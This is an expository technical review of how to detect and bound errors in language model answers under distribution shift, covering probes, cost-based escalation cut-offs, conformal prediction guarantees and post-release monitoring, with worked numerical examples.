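The score is 0.9 if the probe is 90% confident in the word the model gave, and −0.9, a strong warning, if it is 90% confident in a different word. This score had an AUROC 0.08 higher than the model's own confidence. The probe's confidence without the sign added nothing measurable, because a probe can be confident in the right answer when the model has given a wrong one.

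Ravulapalli and colleagues then froze the probes for six models, five of them from the first test, and changed the conditions in three ways: new nouns and action words, new distracting text, and a different amount of distraction. The probes' average advantage over the model's confidence was 0.10, compared with 0.12 without a shift, and it was positive for every model under each change. When they combined two changes, the probe's advantage turned negative for one model, falling as low as −0.15.

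This is the most encouraging result on shift, but the task suits a probe unusually well because the right answer was always in the prompt and always one word from a short list. Without a shift, entropy over the possible answers, which needs no probe, was nearly as good. The probe led by 0.025 (95% interval −0.025 to 0.078), and the study reports no comparison with entropy under shift. A similar probe might help when a model misreads a document it has been given, but nobody has yet shown this on realistic text.

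### What probes add to output signals

An accurate probe can still add little if signals that are easier to obtain already contain the same information. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) combined the text of the question and answer, token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement between samples into one predictor, then added a probe. The probe raised AUROC by at most 0.004 on a task where models had to name entries in cybersecurity catalogues, and by between 0.03 and 0.06 on multiple-choice questions.

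The gain on the catalogue task was tiny partly because there was little room to improve. For one model, the names it produced were enough to predict errors with an AUROC of 0.98. The same names could appear in both training and testing, and a predictor that has memorised which names are fake may be of little use once the model invents new ones. The main comparison therefore shows that probes can be redundant under reference conditions, but it does not show that they would be redundant after a shift.

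Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found that some apparently hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. It answered "yes" every time, though half were invalid, because the score for "yes" was always higher than the score for "no". The difference between the two scores still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89 without any training, compared with 0.96 for a probe. Moving the cut-off for this difference raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's lead over the score difference shrank to less than 0.01.

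Villuri and colleagues found that, for ordinary written answers, ten features of the visible text matched or beat probes on new data. They also warn that rough automatic labels can make a probe's signal appear to carry over between datasets. If the labelling rule makes the same mistakes on both, a probe can learn those mistakes on one and score well on the other.

Some evidence does favour probes. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a study of models that reuse their layers several times, found that activations early in the reasoning did little to improve predictions of correctness across questions once the baseline included question difficulty. But they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty can't do. Orgad and colleagues used a probe to pick one of 30 sampled answers to each question. This raised accuracy by 30 to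 40 points for some kinds of error, but the questions were of the same type the probe was trained on.

Probes would be most valuable for mistakes that a model repeats in every sample, because comparing samples can't reveal them, but the signal seems weaker for these mistakes. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to recognise different kinds of response. AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions on which the model gave many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for those on which it kept repeating one wrong answer.

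These results support using a probe as an extra signal when the task is close to the probe's training data and the user already has the activations. After a shift, token probability or entropy is the safer default, because it has no training set of its own that the new inputs could differ from. Neither is always accurate, but a trained probe's accuracy can fall below chance without any visible change in its scores.

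### Testing a probe before relying on it

The test should measure what the probe adds, using the same questions throughout:

gain = AUROC(output signals and probe) − AUROC(output signals alone)

The output signals should include token probability, entropy, answer length, an estimate of the question's difficulty and, where the compute budget allows, agreement between samples. Stated confidence alone is too weak a baseline for a probe.

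The developer should then measure the gain on a whole condition that the training data left out, such as a language, a product or a type of task. The layer, the token and the direction of the score have to stay as they were under the reference conditions, because choosing the best layer on the shifted data would use labels that the developer won't have in real use. Small gains need caution, since Campos and colleagues saw AUROC vary by up to 0.02 when they reran the same set-up on different machines.

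AUROC among answers to the same question shows whether the probe does more than recognise hard questions. Restricting AUROC to answers with at least 80% confidence shows whether the probe can find silent failures, since a probe that mostly catches errors the model already hedged may still have a high overall AUROC. Someone should also read a sample of the answers labelled wrong, because these often include refusals and requests for clarification.

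Replacing the model means retesting the probe and probably retraining it, because another version can encode the same text differently.

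## Setting the threshold for answering, abstaining or escalating

A warning signal is useful only once someone decides which scores are too low to accept. Raising the cut-off removes wrong answers, but it also lowers the *answer rate*, the share of questions that the system answers itself. For example, the five-sample check on Apple's model removed over 90% of the wrong answers but declined about 70% of the questions. When a system doesn't answer a question, it can *abstain*, leaving the user without an answer, or *escalate*, passing the question to a person.

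### Working out a cut-off from costs

Suppose an insurer uses a model to answer customers' questions. A wrong answer costs €40 on average, and having an employee review an answer costs €4. If an answer has a probability p of being right, sending it without review costs (1 − p) × €40 on average. That is less than €4 when p is above 0.90. In general,

cut-off = 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of a wrong answer)

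DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this cut-off minimises expected cost if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. The formula also assumes that reviewers are always right.

Now suppose the insurer receives 1,000 questions, and the model's confidence is well calibrated:

| Confidence | Questions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 400 | 8 |
| 0.92 | 300 | 24 |
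| 0.80 | 200 | 40 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 50 |

Each possible cut-off gives a different answer rate, error rate and cost:

| Answers sent without review | Answer rate | Error rate among them | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 12.2% | €4,880 | €0 | €4,880 |
| Confidence 0.80 or more | 90% | 8.0% | €2,880 | €400 | €3,280 |
| Confidence 0.92 or more | 70% | 4.6% | €1,280 | €1,200 | €2,480 |
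| Confidence 0.98 or more | 40% | 2.0% | €320 | €2,400 | €2,720 |
| None | 0% | – | €0 | €4,000 | €4,000 |

The cheapest policy is to send the answers in the top two groups, which meet the cut-off of 0.90. A stricter policy would more than halve the error rate, but the extra reviews would cost more than the errors they prevent.

At night, when no employee is available, the system can only answer or abstain. If abstaining costs €10 because the customer has to call back, the cut-off drops to 1 − 10 ÷ 40 = 0.75, and the system should also answer the questions at 0.80. Reviewers' mistakes lower the cut-off too. If employees get 2% of their reviews wrong, the average cost of a review rises to €4 + 0.02 × €40 = €4.80, and the cut-off becomes 0.88. *READY or Not* (2026) likewise treats human review as part of the system when testing agents in companies, with its own outcomes and costs.

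The harm an error does also depends on the question. Giving a customer the wrong opening hours does less harm than wrongly confirming that a policy covers an operation. *UtilityBench* (2026) points out that earlier work on selective answering leaves open how to evaluate decisions whose consequences vary in this way. The insurer could set a separate cut-off for each type of question, but it would need enough labelled examples of each type to check its cut-off.

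### What miscalibration costs

Suppose a shift lowers accuracy by 10 points in every group while confidence stays the same. At the cut-off of 0.90, the system still sends 700 answers, but 102 of them are now wrong. The total cost rises to €5,280, made up of €4,080 for wrong answers and €1,200 for employee review. Having employees review everything would cost €4,000.

In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) measured such losses in *typed decision models*, which take a text, a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option. They compared Laya, which has public weights, with Jev, which is available only through its vendor's interface. Both had to choose the intent behind short requests to a voice assistant, such as asking for the weather.

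If a wrong decision costs as much as ten reviews, the formula gives a cut-off of 0.90. On Portuguese requests, one version of Laya then cost 0.99 reviews per request as released and 0.79 after temperature scaling. Sending every request to a person would cost 1 review per request, so the unscaled model saved almost nothing. If a wrong decision costs as much as 100 reviews, Laya cost 3.04 reviews per request before scaling and 1.28 after, both worse than sending every request to a person. Jev was better calibrated, and at the 10-to-1 ratio it cost 0.248, close to the 0.234 that Brom and Weigang achieved by fitting the cut-off to labelled examples.

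Developers with labelled examples can keep the original confidence scores and fit a separate cut-off for each group of inputs, instead of correcting the scores first. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) compares the two approaches on Laya, counting each wrong answer as a loss of 1. Both reduced the loss by up to 0.028 per item compared with a single cut-off on the uncorrected scores. Correcting the scores within a group doesn't change their order, so a cut-off on the new scale accepts the same answers as some cut-off on the old one.

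### Leaving the decision to the model

A developer could also ask the model whether to act or escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this with eight models on decisions such as approving loans and moderating comments. They told each model how accurate a prediction was likely to be and found the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. This implicit cut-off was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. Two other models had cut-offs above 100%, so they tended to escalate even when the prediction was almost certain to be right.

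Telling models the costs of errors and reviews helped only partly. When an error costs four times as much as a review, the right confidence cut-off for acting is 75%. GPT-5-mini chose correctly between acting and escalating 64.7% of the time without being told the costs, 75.8% when told, and 87.1% when also allowed to reason more. For Qwen3.5-9B, stating the costs made almost no difference unless the model could also reason at length.

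After training on worked examples of the cost calculation, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly almost every time, even on a type of decision left out of the training. When the researchers stopped giving it the prediction's accuracy, it made up a figure, and its score dropped to about 84%. The calculation is therefore easy to teach, and ordinary software can do it without error, but getting a reliable probability is hard, especially after a shift.

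### Split conformal prediction

Sometimes nobody can put a price on an error, and a client or regulator asks for a fixed error rate instead. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, meets such a target by giving a set of possible answers. Its *coverage* is the share of cases in which the set contains the right answer. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for a target coverage of 1 − α:

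1. The developer collects n labelled examples that played no part in training the model.
2. For each example, the developer calculates a score that is higher when the right answer fits the model's prediction less well. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
3. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score ranked ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
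4. For each new question, the system scores every possible answer and admits those at or below the threshold.

With 99 examples and α = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the prediction set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. For a question with four options whose probabilities are 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, the set contains the top two. If the probabilities are 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, it contains only the first. A simple policy is to give the answer when the set contains exactly one option and escalate otherwise.

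With α = 0.1, the method needs at least nine examples to set a threshold, though nine are too few for a dependable one. With eight, the rank would be 9, but there are only eight examples to rank, so the system has to admit every answer. Even with 99, the true coverage of a particular threshold typically varies by about 3 points either way, because 90% coverage is an average over all the sets of examples the developer might have drawn.

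### The step of the proof that a shift breaks

The guarantee requires the labelled examples and the new question to be *exchangeable*, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source meet this condition. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, set out the proof, which is short. With 99 examples and no tied scores, it goes like this:

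1. Add the score of the new question's right answer to the 99 other scores and sort all 100.
2. Because the examples and the new question are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It is therefore among the 90 smallest with a probability of 90%.
3. If it is among the 90 smallest, at most 89 of the other scores are below it, so it cannot exceed their 90th smallest score, which is the threshold.
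4. The set therefore contains the right answer with a probability of 90%.

A shift breaks step 2. If the new questions are harder, their right answers tend to have higher scores, so the new score lands among the top ten ranks more than 10% of the time. The other steps still hold because they only involve counting. The procedure can't detect the problem because it never receives the right answer to the new question.

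The proof needs no assumption about how good the model is, because a poor model gets larger sets. But the 90% coverage is an average over all questions. It could be 98% on common diseases and 60% on rare ones and still average 90%. No method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual input without further assumptions. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that, for numerical predictions, such a guarantee would generally require infinitely wide intervals.

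### Giving more weight to similar examples

If the mix of inputs changes in a known way, a developer can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to labelled examples that resemble the new inputs. Tibshirani and colleagues define the weight as

weight of an input = how common it is in the new conditions ÷ how common it was among the labelled examples

Suppose 20% of a hospital's labelled questions concern rare diseases, but half of its new questions do. A question about a rare disease then has a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5, and any other question has a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625. The developer sorts the scores as before and sets the threshold at the score where the examples up to that point make up 90% of the total weight. That total includes the weight of the new question, whose score the developer treats as infinitely high because it is unknown.

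The weights have a price, because the threshold now depends mostly on a few examples. A common estimate of the effective number of examples is

(sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

The hospital gives 80 of its 100 labelled questions a weight of 0.625 and the other 20 a weight of 2.5, so its effective sample size is 100² ÷ (80 × 0.625² + 20 × 2.5²) = 64. Its threshold will vary as much as if the hospital had set it using 64 equally weighted questions.

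Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. With a coverage target of 90%, ordinary conformal prediction reached 90.2% without a shift and 82.2% after one. Weighting restored coverage to 90.8% with the true weights. Coverage was 91.0% when they estimated the weights by training a classifier to distinguish the labelled examples from the new inputs, which needs no new labels. But each input had only five variables.

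The guarantee holds only if the right answer to a given input has not changed. If a tax rate changes, customers' questions about it look the same as before, so every weight stays near 1 and the method corrects nothing. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses that the developer must also know the weights or estimate them accurately. As with any reweighting, the labelled examples must also cover the new kinds of input.

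The weights are hard to estimate for text. A classifier can often tell medical from legal questions almost perfectly, so a new legal question may get an enormous weight and most medical examples almost none. Once the new question's own weight exceeds 10% of the total, the threshold for 90% coverage becomes infinite and the system has to include every answer in the set, which guarantees that the right answer is there but makes the set useless.

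*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to text under the name DS-CP. An embedding model converts each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings have similar numbers. A classifier trained on these lists distinguishes the labelled prompts from a batch of unlabelled prompts from the new domain, and its output gives the weights. DS-CP then replaces the new question's weight with the largest weight among the labelled examples, which prevents a single unusual prompt from making the threshold infinite.

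The researchers tested DS-CP on 16 open models with exam questions from 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model fell below 90% coverage on some pairs, and several did so on more than half. DS-CP raised every model's median coverage and made the prediction sets modestly larger. It helped most where ordinary coverage was worst and changed little where coverage was already sufficient.

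DS-CP offers a weaker guarantee than the original method. Coverage is at least 90% minus a gap that depends on how much the scores differ between the labelled examples and the new domain. Measuring that gap would require labelled answers from the new domain, which the developer lacks. Lin and colleagues note that a poor embedding model or classifier makes the method less effective. Their test suits a company that is about to move a system into a new department and already has a batch of that department's questions. It is less relevant to a service that receives unfamiliar questions one at a time.

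Some shifts leave the inputs unchanged, so there is nothing to reweight. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) studies groups of models that see each other's answers. When all the other models gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell from 90% to 74% on the same questions. On questions where the model had low confidence, coverage fell from 87% to 47%.

### The same model and data with different settings

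Changing technical settings can have the same effect. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the model, questions and prompt fixed. They varied only the temperature and the number of bits used to store each of the model's numbers (16, 8 or 4). Companies often use fewer bits to save memory. The researchers tested the 12 combinations of four temperatures and three bit sizes on eight models with up to about 7 billion parameters.

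Lowering the temperature after setting the threshold can remove the right answer from the set. Suppose a question has two options, and the right one's output score is 2 points lower than the wrong one's. At a temperature of 2, the right option has a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e^(2 ÷ 2)) = 0.27, so its conformal score is 0.73. At a temperature of 0.5, its probability is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(2 ÷ 0.5)) = 0.02, and its conformal score is 0.98. A threshold of 0.80 set at the higher temperature would include the right option at that temperature but exclude it at the lower one.

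The largest effect was on MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options. The system in use had a 4-bit format and a temperature of 0.5, and the target coverage was 90%. The table averages the results over the eight models:

| How the researchers set the threshold | Coverage | Average answers per set |
|---|---|---|
| With the settings in use | 0.902 | 7.1 |
| With other settings, on average | 0.639 | 4.0 |
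| With the worst choice of other settings | 0.508 | 2.6 |
| With examples from all 12 combinations pooled | 0.686 | 4.4 |
| Largest threshold of the 12 combinations | 0.92 | 7.5 |
| Largest threshold among plausible combinations | 0.97 | 8.6 |

The mismatched systems produced smaller sets because they left out many of the right answers. An operator looking only at set size would have thought these systems were better, because they narrowed each question down to fewer answers.

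These figures come from the conditions in which a mismatch did the most harm. With a range of temperatures in use, coverage under mismatched settings averaged 0.842. With the original low temperature, it averaged 0.827 on a set of common-sense questions and was within a few points of the target on a set of commands for mobile phones. For one model on a text classification task, a mismatch raised coverage. The averages can't separate the effects of temperature and number format, because both could differ between calibration and use. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no rule that predicts which changes do harm.

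The simpler of the two cautious remedies tested sets a threshold for each combination of settings on a list and always uses the largest. This guarantees the target coverage under every combination on the list. On MMLU-Pro, it added only 0.4 answers per set compared with the correct threshold, because the settings in use already needed one of the largest thresholds. The increase was much larger on a task with 14 categories, where the average set for Google's Gemma 2 2B grew from 3.5 to 6.0 categories.

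The other remedy uses the model's predictions to infer which settings are probably in use, then applies the largest threshold among them. It must allow for errors in both this inference and the answers, so it uses a stricter threshold for each combination. Gemma's average prediction set grew to 10.8 of the 14 categories. On MMLU-Pro, the sets for two Qwen models included nearly every option, which would send almost every question to a person.

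An operator who knows the settings in advance can calibrate with them instead of using either remedy. Even then, the average prediction set on MMLU-Pro contained 7.1 answers. A 90% coverage guarantee is therefore little help in judging how useful a model is unless the size of the sets is also known.

### Promising an accuracy for the answers a system gives

Coverage also differs from accuracy among the answers that reach the user. Suppose 400 of 1,000 questions get a set with one answer, and the system gives those answers without review. With 90% coverage, about 100 of the 1,000 sets miss the right answer. If all 100 were among the one-answer sets, a quarter of the answers given would be wrong. A client who wants at most 5% of those answers to be wrong needs a guarantee that covers the one-answer sets specifically.

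The obvious method is to choose the lowest cut-off at which 95% of the accepted answers in a labelled sample are right. Brom and Weigang show that this is unreliable because the search stops as soon as the sample reaches 95%, which leaves the true accuracy about as likely to be below 95% as above it. In 190 evaluations, they drew thousands of calibration samples and counted how often the chosen cut-off missed the target accuracy. The miss rate was clearly above 5%, the most they allowed, in 147 of the 190.

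A more careful method, Learn then Test, kept it in all 190. It starts from the highest cut-off and works down. At each one, it calculates the probability that a system with a true accuracy of exactly 95% would do at least as well on the sample. If that probability is 5% or less, the method moves to the next lower cut-off. Otherwise it stops and keeps the last one that passed.

Such proof takes many labels. Guaranteeing 95% accuracy requires at least 59 accepted answers in the sample, even if all of them are right, because 0.95⁵⁹ is the first power of 0.95 below 0.05. Guaranteeing 99% requires 299. Models also answer fewer questions with Learn then Test. Averaged over the evaluations, Jev decided 478 of 1,000 requests with it and 659 with the obvious method. Versions of Laya without extra training decided 89 and 277.

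### Slack

Learn then Test still requires exchangeable examples. Brom and Weigang therefore tested whether an accuracy target set in English would hold in other languages. They calibrated Jev on 1,000 English requests with a target of 95%, then applied the same cut-off to other requests in 52 language versions, including English. In English, 96.2% of the accepted answers were right. Accepted answers met the target in only 8 of the other 51 versions, whichever method set the cut-off.

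The researchers explain this with *slack*:

slack = accuracy among accepted answers − promised accuracy

Slack is how far accuracy can fall without breaking a promise. In English, accuracy on accepted answers was 96.2% and the promise was 95%, which left 1.2 points of slack. Out of 1,000 accepted answers, 38 were wrong and the promise allowed 50, so a new language could add at most 12 errors. The promise held in every language version that lost up to 1.1 points and failed in every version that lost 1.2 or more. The losses ranged from 0.3 to 9.4 points and were among the largest in Javanese, Swahili, Khmer and Welsh.

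Jev's expected calibration error stayed between 0.009 and 0.030 in every language, so its confidence fell roughly in step with its accuracy, but the system still missed its target in Welsh. Jev had been accurate enough in English that a very low confidence cut-off met the target, and the system accepted more than 99% of the requests. When confidence fell in Welsh, most answers were still above that cut-off. A cut-off of 0.95 would probably have come closer to meeting the target, because well-calibrated answers above 0.95 are right at least 95% of the time, but it would also have sent more requests to people.

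A change as ordinary as typing errors can lower accuracy enough to break a guarantee. Jev lost only 0.7 to 2.2 points of accuracy on average in 12 tests with added typos, some of which also included other changes such as missing accents. Its 95% guarantee, calibrated on clean text, failed in 9 of them. For a version of Laya fine-tuned on Portuguese requests, the guarantee failed in 11 of 12. On new requests from the same dataset, that version's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 96.5%, and a stricter 99% guarantee set with Learn then Test failed for 30% of the calibration samples.

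An operator can raise the confidence cut-off to get more margin above the accuracy it has promised. On 1,000 Portuguese requests, Jev made 53 errors when it answered everything. Sending the 10% it was least confident about to people removed 32 of those errors, or one for about every three reviews. The remaining 900 answers were 97.7% right, 2.7 points above a promised accuracy of 95%. Sending the next 10% took about six reviews per error removed. The margin an operator needs depends on the largest drop in accuracy it expects, which tests under changed conditions can estimate.

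Recalibrating in each language helps, but it requires labels and lowers the answer rate. Brom and Weigang used 1,000 labelled requests per language to recalibrate Laya. With Learn then Test, the released model met the 95% guarantee in 35 of 51 language versions, but it typically decided only 45 of 1,000 requests. The model trained on Portuguese typically decided 752 but met the guarantee in only 20 language versions. These counts are rough because each rests on a single set of 1,000 test requests.

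For some tasks, no confidence cut-off can deliver the target accuracy. The researchers asked the models to predict how fact-checkers had rated political claims on a six-level scale, given only the claim. Only 45% of Jev's 20 most confident answers were right, and no method accepted any answers at a target of 90%. Conformal prediction still reached about 90% coverage on the same task, but only by producing sets that contained around four of the six ratings.

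### Checking an offer of a guaranteed error rate

A buyer offered a guaranteed error rate should ask which inputs, settings and model version it covers. For the inputs, the supplier should be able to show a record of the reference conditions and say whether the labelled examples include the typing errors and unusual requests that real users produce. If the supplier has reweighted the examples, the buyer should ask which new inputs determined the weights and why the same input should still have the same right answer.

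The settings include the temperature, the number format, the prompt and any tools. If the supplier can change them without notice, the guarantee should cover every combination it might use. A new model version needs a new threshold, even if its average accuracy is higher.

The buyer should also ask what the percentage measures. "95% guaranteed" may refer to sets of several answers or to single answers, and the average over all questions may be much higher than the figure for the buyer's own. The answer rate shows how much work the system will save, and the slack shows how large a change can occur before the guarantee fails. The cheapest test is to label a few hundred of the buyer's own recent questions, run them through the system exactly as the supplier will deliver it, and count the errors among the answers it accepts. With 300 accepted answers, a 95% guarantee allows 15 errors on average,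 and 25 or more would be very unlikely if the guarantee held.

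## Monitoring after release

A test before release describes the system and its users only at that time. After release, the operator has to keep checking whether the inputs have changed, whether accuracy has fallen and whether someone has altered the system. The operator can check for changes in the inputs using only the new questions, but measuring accuracy also requires correct answers to some of them. Detecting changes to the system requires sending it the same set of questions repeatedly.

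### Changes in the inputs

A *two-sample test* estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one between two sets of data. To apply it to text, the operator uses an embedding model to turn the old and new questions into lists of numbers, then compares the lists.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the old and new questions at one position in the lists at a time. It finds the value where the share of old questions below that value differs most from the share of new ones. If 30% of the old questions and 55% of the new ones fall below it, the difference is 0.25. With 1,000 positions, some will differ by chance, so the operator divides the accepted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. A 5% rate becomes 0.005% for each position.

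The other way to detect a shift is to train a classifier to tell old questions from new ones, then test it on questions it hasn't seen. On a test of 100 old and 100 new questions, random guessing gets about 100 right and reaches 115 or more only about 2% of the time, so a score that high suggests a shift. The classifier also identifies the new questions least like the old ones, so a person can read them.

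Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared such tests on images that they had distorted, rotated or removed from one category. The best method ran the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the probabilities from the image classifier already in use. It detected 47% of the shifts from 100 new images and 79% from 10,000. Large shifts were much easier to detect than small ones:

| New images | Small shifts detected | Medium | Large |
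|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 38% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 66% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 54% | 76% | 100% |

Some alarms came from harmless changes. In one experiment, the reference photographs showed 100 objects from one side and the new ones showed them from the other. The test detected the change, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new photographs. The test also raised an alarm on the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in one set leaned slightly to the right.

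To find out whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the new inputs that look least like the old ones and checking the model's accuracy on them. This takes far fewer labels than checking every input. It underestimates overall accuracy if the model has trouble only with the strangest inputs, so it works better as an early warning than as an estimate.

The size of a shift is also a poor predictor of the harm it does. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used real requests to OpenAI models. They fine-tuned three small models on requests from one period, user group or place and tested them on requests from another. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a matched model fine-tuned on requests from the new condition. They measured similarity with MAUVE, an embedding-based score that is near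 1 for similar sets of text and near 0 for very different ones.

| New requests come from | MAUVE | Lost to matched model | Beat matched model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random split | 0.96 | – | – |
| A later period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Another user group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Another place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Requests from another user group looked the most familiar, but the models did almost as badly on them as on requests from another place. The contrast with requests from later periods may be partly due to the experiment's design. In that comparison, the matched model had also trained on the earlier months, so it shared much of its training data with the model it was compared with. Losing a comparison also means only that GPT-4o preferred the other answer, so the losing answer may still be correct.

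Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, stayed close to its level for random splits. An operator who monitored only perplexity would probably have missed most of these shifts.

No test on inputs can detect a concept shift that leaves the questions the same. If the sales tax rate changes overnight, people will keep asking a tax assistant about it in the same words, so the test detects nothing even though answers based on the old rate are now wrong. Rerunning old test questions won't reveal the error either if the answer key still contains the old rate. An operator can guard against this by listing the facts the system depends on and having someone check each one against its original source by a set date.

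### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods try to estimate accuracy from the system's outputs alone. The simplest uses mean confidence as the estimate, so a mean of 85% suggests that 85% of the answers are right. This works only while the model is well calibrated in the new conditions. Otherwise, the estimate can be off by as much as the expected calibration error. That error averaged 16 points for Zollo and colleagues' agreement-based scores on new factual questions.

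Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a better method, average thresholded confidence:

1. The operator measures accuracy on labelled reference examples, say 90%.
2. The operator finds the confidence level that 90% of those examples exceed, say 0.62.
3. The estimated accuracy in new conditions is the share of new answers with confidence above 0.62. If 78% exceed it, the estimate is 78%.

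The method doesn't need calibrated confidence scores, but the same cut-off has to suit the new conditions. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on a range of image and text classification tasks.

Garg and colleagues also proved that no method of this kind can work for every shift. Even if you know the old data and the new inputs perfectly, you can't determine accuracy without an assumption about how the right answers relate to the new inputs. For example, suppose an abuse filter flags every message that contains a certain phrase. In the reference data, 500 of 1,000 messages are abusive. The phrase occurs in 300 of the abusive messages and 50 of the harmless ones, so the filter correctly flags 300 messages and correctly passes 450, which makes it right on 750.

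On a new forum, only 150 of 1,000 messages contain the phrase. There are at least two possible explanations:

| | Abuse is rarer | The phrase is rarer |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | How often abusive and harmless messages contain the phrase | How likely a message is to be abusive, given whether it contains the phrase |
| Right on messages with the phrase | 60 of 150 | 129 of 150 |
| Right on messages without it | 810 of 850 | 588 of 850 |
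| Accuracy | 87% | 72% |

The first explanation is a label shift and the second is a covariate shift. The messages look the same in both cases, so no calculation on unlabelled messages can show whether accuracy has risen to 87% or fallen to 72%. An operator can work out the right figure if they know which kind of shift has occurred, but they have to learn that from something other than the unlabelled messages.

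Agreement between models has the same limit. According to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), agreement can increase under a shift while the predictions are consistently wrong. The paper suggests combining the predictions of a specialised model with those of a broadly trained one, since their training differs. That should expose errors caused by narrow training, but two models that both learned the old tax rate would still agree on it.

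### Using a language model as the judge

Many companies use a second language model to grade the answers. An operator can estimate how often this judge is wrong by comparing its grades with human grades on the same answers, but the usual correction for its errors fails when accuracy changes.

Suppose the judge accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Under reference conditions, the system is right 90% of the time, so the judge accepts 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 87.5% of the answers. The obvious correction is to add the missing 2.5 points. After a shift, accuracy falls to 60% and the judge accepts 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 65%. Adding 2.5 points gives 67.5%, which is far too high. A better formula uses the judge's two error rates separately:

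accuracy = (share accepted − share of wrong answers accepted) ÷ (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

This gives (0.65 − 0.20) ÷ (0.95 − 0.20) = 60%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) compares several estimators in simulations and finds that an estimator of this type stays unbiased when accuracy changes, while most others don't. But this estimator assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. If the new questions are also harder for the judge, people have to mark some of the new answers.

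### Checking a sample of answers

The most dependable way to measure accuracy is to have people check a random sample of recent answers. Complaints can't replace it, because users rarely complain about errors they haven't noticed. If 180 of 200 checked answers are right, the estimate is 90%, and its margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 200) = 0.042

or about 4 points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many answers. A weekly sample of 200 will therefore reveal a fall from 90% to 75% at once, but a fall to 87% could easily pass for chance.

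When the sample contains no errors, the operator can limit the possible error rate with the same calculation as for an accuracy guarantee. Finding no errors among 150 confident answers puts their error rate below about 2%, because at a 2% error rate the chance of finding none would be 0.98¹⁵⁰, or just under 5%. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers checked, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers without an error. These limits also assume that the checkers make no mistakes.

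Sampling by confidence level directs more of this work to silent failures. Suppose a system gives 8,000 confident answers and 2,000 less confident ones in a week, and reviewers check 150 of the first kind and 50 of the second:

| | Share of all answers | Checked | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 80% | 150 | 3 | 2% |
| Less confident | 20% | 50 | 15 | 30% |

The overall error rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%. Dividing the 18 errors by 200 would give 9%, which is too high because the sample contains too many of the less confident answers. The margin of error is 3.1 points, against 3.7 for a simple random sample of the same size. The rate for confident answers alone is much less certain. With 3 errors in 150, it could plausibly be from about 0.4% to 6%.

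The operator can also divide the sample by topic or language, since a serious drop in quality in one small group hardly changes the average. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a mild drop in quality limited to one topic. A single test across all topics never detected it, even when a strong judge graded 30% of the answers. Separate tests for each topic detected it with the same amount of grading, though not in every run.

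### Checking continuously without constant false alarms

An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate is designed to be run once. If an operator runs one every week for a year and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%. Li tested a common method of monitoring a judge, which repeats the test after every new score. The method raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated runs in which nothing had changed, and in 67% on a second dataset.

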